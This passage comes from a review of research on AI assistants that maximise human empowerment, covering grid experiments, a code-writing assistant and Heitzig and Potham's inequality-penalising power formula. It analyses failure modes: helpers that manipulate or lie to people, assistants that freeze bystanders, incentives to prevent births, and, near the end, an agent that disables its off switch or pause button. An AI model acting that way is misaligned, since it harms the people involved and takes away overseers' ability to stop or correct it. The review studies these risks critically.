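Cannell rejects the first three and so accepts the last. The case for convergence rests partly on the theorems about forks and larger sets of outcomes, which cover only some environments. Cannell adds that it would also be good news if convergence were false, because AI systems would then have less reason to seek power. If convergence is real, a way to approximate the shared early steps should be useful, although it need not be a good final goal. The third statement is the easiest to reject, because it is hard to see how a capable system could work with people without learning to predict them.

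In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the formulas for the selfish and altruistic policies differ only in whose empowerment they contain. But the researchers specified for each program which pendulum belonged to the other agent and what that agent could do. A general AI system would have to find the people in a world model it had learned itself. Cannell accepts that this is a fundamental problem, but replies that a selfish system would have the same difficulty finding itself. The two cases aren't quite equal, though, because an agent has a record of its own actions but has to infer what a person knows and can do.

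Even if the last statement is true, it means only that a helper is about as easy to build as a selfish agent, not that people would welcome the help. Byrnes worried that such a system might change the person instead of serving them. For example, the owner who nearly always leaves the faulty light switch up has an effective empowerment of 0.21 bits, and a helper could raise that to 0.53 bits by persuading the owner to set the switch at random. The owner would control the lamp no better than before, and might have preferred to keep it on.

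Using channel capacity removes this incentive, since capacity doesn't depend on habit, but capacity also counts actions the person could never work out how to take. If the helper's score instead depends on what the person believes, the helper has an incentive to lie. Someone in a locked room will think they have more options if the helper tells them that a broken lever opens the door.

People also sometimes want fewer options. A protester may ask to be tied to a tree, or someone who has lived for centuries may want to stop living. Cannell concedes that a system maximising only the long-lived person's empowerment would never favour that choice.

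### Helping without knowing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared a helper that maximises a person's empowerment with one that tries to guess the person's goal. Heavy blocks surround a simulated person on a grid, and only the helper can move them. The helper can see the blocks and the person but not the goal. The empowerment-maximising helper estimates empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible continuations and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct arrangements of person and blocks they produce. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

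| Helper | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Guesses among all cells | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

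The guessing helper failed when it put a block on top of the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new evidence, so neither of them did anything useful for the rest of the trial. The empowerment helper avoided this but was slower, because it also opened paths that the person didn't need. Guessing is therefore better when the helper has a short list of goals that includes the right one.

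Du and colleagues then tested an autopilot with real people, who had to land a simulated spacecraft. Exact empowerment took too long to compute, so they rewarded the autopilot for keeping the craft's possible end positions widely spread. It learned to keep the craft stable, and people landed successfully more often. But landing uses up options, so an autopilot that puts too much weight on this reward keeps hovering when the pilot wants to land.

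Franzmeyer and colleagues used a simpler measure, the variety of states that another agent, the leader, could reach within a few steps. The helper can learn this by watching the leader, without a simulator or a list of the leader's possible actions. They leave out variety caused by the helper's own actions, because otherwise the helper could score well by moving at random. Like path entropy, though, the measure can rise because of chance events that the leader doesn't control.

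In one of their grids, a door stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. In another, the leader's reward is at the closed end of a tunnel. Cannell writes that the helper opened the door, and that it moved aside to let the leader into the tunnel when the horizon was long enough but stood in the way when the horizon was short.

In an open hall, the leader can reach 13 cells within two steps, but only three from the end of a long tunnel, so a helper that looks two steps ahead keeps the leader in the hall. If the helper looks far enough ahead for the leader to walk to the end of the tunnel and back, the leader loses almost no options by going in, while blocking the entrance removes every cell in the tunnel from those the leader can reach. A parent who stops a child from taking a demanding course because it leaves no free evenings this term makes the same mistake as the two-step helper.

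In a game of tag, helpers that maximised the leader's choices protected it better than helpers trained directly on the leader's reward. Cannell suggests this was because the choice-maximising helpers got feedback more often.

Later work concentrated on larger worlds. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues train a neural network to recognise which states followed from a person's actions and which were chosen at random, and use it to estimate effective empowerment. On the easiest version of Du and colleagues' grid, the new method ended up with similar rewards to theirs but learned more slowly. On the harder versions, it earned much more, while Du and colleagues' method did worse than a helper that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also applied their method to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game with many more possible states.

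### Writing the obvious part of a program

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. They start from the fact that a programmer's next words can't carry more information about the rest of the program than there is uncertainty about those words. Predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence, and an assistant may as well write it.

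To train the assistant, the researchers cut a finished program at a random point and use a language model to estimate how probable the real continuation is. They keep the longest opening part of the continuation whose combined probability is above a threshold, and train the assistant to write that much and stop. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6. The combined probability is 0.92 after three pieces and 0.55 after four. With a threshold of 0.8, about the level used in the simulations, the assistant would write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

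The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because unpredictable text may be unimportant. A programmer may be as likely to choose one variable name as another, and the assistant will stop there just as it would at a choice between two algorithms.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 554 programming problems, with a larger language model simulating the programmer. The models used are all now well behind the best. The table shows the share of problems solved with the method and the highest share solved with any alternative assistant. The alternatives were either untrained or trained to write completions of a set or random length.

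| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Trained to empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The empowering assistant came first every time, though its lead in the fourth row is small enough to be due to chance. Ellis and colleagues report an average gain of 192 per cent over one baseline, but gains near that size appear only when Llama 3.1 8B is the assistant, and only against the weakest baselines.

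In a study with 18 people, 14 said they would enjoy using the empowering assistant more than an untrained one whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens, or short pieces of text. The empowering assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. They liked an assistant that interrupted less, but because the other one was untrained, the study can't show how much of the preference came from the choice of where to end each suggestion.

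### The bystander

All these helpers serve one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander whom the assistant is not told to help. On five-by-five grids, the user and the bystander each walk towards their own goals while the assistant moves boxes. Yang and colleagues count the bystander as disempowered by the assistant if its effective empowerment over three steps is lower than with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each set of abilities and recorded how often this happened.

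| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Walk around and push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Walk around, push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. This failure to help counts as disempowerment because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box.

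The freezing ability produced the largest difference between the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander as interference. The other assistant's estimate of empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing.

The percentages come from small grids in which the generator starts the user where boxes can trap them, and the bystander never adapts. We can't use these percentages to estimate how often an office assistant would harm a colleague. They do show that an assistant can cause this harm without a hostile objective, and that giving it more abilities doesn't always make the harm worse.

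The obvious remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do.

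### Adding up several people's power

A plain sum ignores who has the power. It would approve of taking 1 bit from someone with only 1 bit if that gave 1.1 bits to someone who already had 10. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power with a formula that penalises inequality:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I)

I is one person's capability-based power in bits, the sum runs over everyone, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality. When ξ is 1, each person adds 1 divided by the effective number of goals they can attain, and the agent tries to keep the total low. Two people with 2 and 8 attainable goals add 1/2 + 1/8, which gives a P of 0.68 bits. If both have 4 goals, the total is 1/2 and P is 1 bit. A plain sum of their power would be 4 bits in both cases.

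The formula follows from conditions like those behind the measure for one person, plus some new ones. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, without reversing their order, must raise the total, and adding an all-powerful person must not change it. Heitzig and Potham chose these conditions because they worry mainly about people losing power, and they relate them to the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights.

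When ξ is 1, if someone with 100 options loses one, another person with 100 must gain two to make up for it, or a person with 200 must gain five. But if two people have two options each, no number of extra options for one can make up for reducing the other to a single option.

This protection weakens as the population grows. Suppose three people have two options each. Taking an option from one person and raising the other two to five options each lowers the sum from 1.5 to 1.4, so the agent would do it. To rule out such a trade in a population of 8 billion, ξ would have to be about 33, and the agent would then disregard almost everyone except the least powerful.

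The formula also treats the set of people as fixed. If the set could change, each newcomer with limited power would add a fraction to the sum and lower the score, even if nobody else lost anything. The agent would then have a reason to prevent births. It would also have a reason to welcome deaths if the dead dropped out of the sum. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics problems are likely to arise.

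The agent judges the long term by adding up its expected penalties over all future moments, giving later ones less weight. This discourages it from leaving people with almost no options now in return for many later. It also chooses actions at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the best one. This is meant to limit the damage if the measure leaves out something important about power.

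### Confirmations, promises and off switches

Heitzig and Potham derive several kinds of behaviour from this objective, including asking for confirmation. Suppose a person wants the agent to do one of two things but gives the wrong order one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces capability by 1 per cent. If the agent obeys the first order, the person's capability for either goal is 0.89. If it waits for the same order twice in a row and starts again when the two differ, capability rises to 0.96. Requiring three matching orders lowers it slightly because of the delay, so the agent asks once and then obeys. Ordinary empowerment does not account for mistakes, so it gives an agent no reason to ask.

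The agent also benefits from making binding promises about how it will respond to people, because they can plan better when they know what it will do. The proof covers the case of one perfectly rational person, and the best promise is to do what the agent would have done anyway.

Less reassuringly, the agent usually disables an off switch that would destroy it, because destroying it would end its help for good. It leaves a pause button working unless its help is very valuable or it expects people to pause it often. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, where the agent's help is worth 10 bits, it leaves the pause button working if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11.

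Their proof, however, raises the number of bits to a power, whereas their objective raises 2 to a power that depends on the number of bits. Correcting this makes the agent much less tolerant of being paused. Suppose a person can attain 1,024 goals with the agent's help and one without it, and a working pause button doubles either number by adding a choice. With the simplest settings, the penalty per step is 1/2,048 while the agent is running and 1/2 while it is paused. If the agent disables the button, the penalty is always 1/1,024. The agent therefore keeps the button only if it expects to be paused for less than about one step in a thousand. If its help only doubled the person's goals, it would nearly always keep the button. An agent that overestimated its usefulness would be the most likely to disable the button, and people would have good reason to pause it.

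Heitzig and Potham expect the agent to follow social norms, share resources fairly and be careful about giving people the means to harm themselves, but do not formally prove that it will. They also expect some unwelcome behaviour. While doing research for people, the agent might gain more power than it gives them, because some of its findings would be useful only to itself. It might also mislead people about each other's intentions if that helped them cooperate, and Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty to discourage such lies.

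The 2025 version of the work includes one experiment, on a small grid where a locked door separates a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the agent fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without knowing the goal. The grid had only one person, so the experiment couldn't test how the agent would divide power among several people. Heitzig and Potham were unsure whether the second stage of their learning method, which trains the agent's policy and its estimates of human power together, would always converge.

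The August 2026 revision leaves larger tests to later papers and calls for independent attempts to find faults in the approach. The approach's greatest weakness may be its model of how people pursue goals. If that model overestimates people's abilities, the agent will treat goals they can't reach as reachable and withhold help they need.
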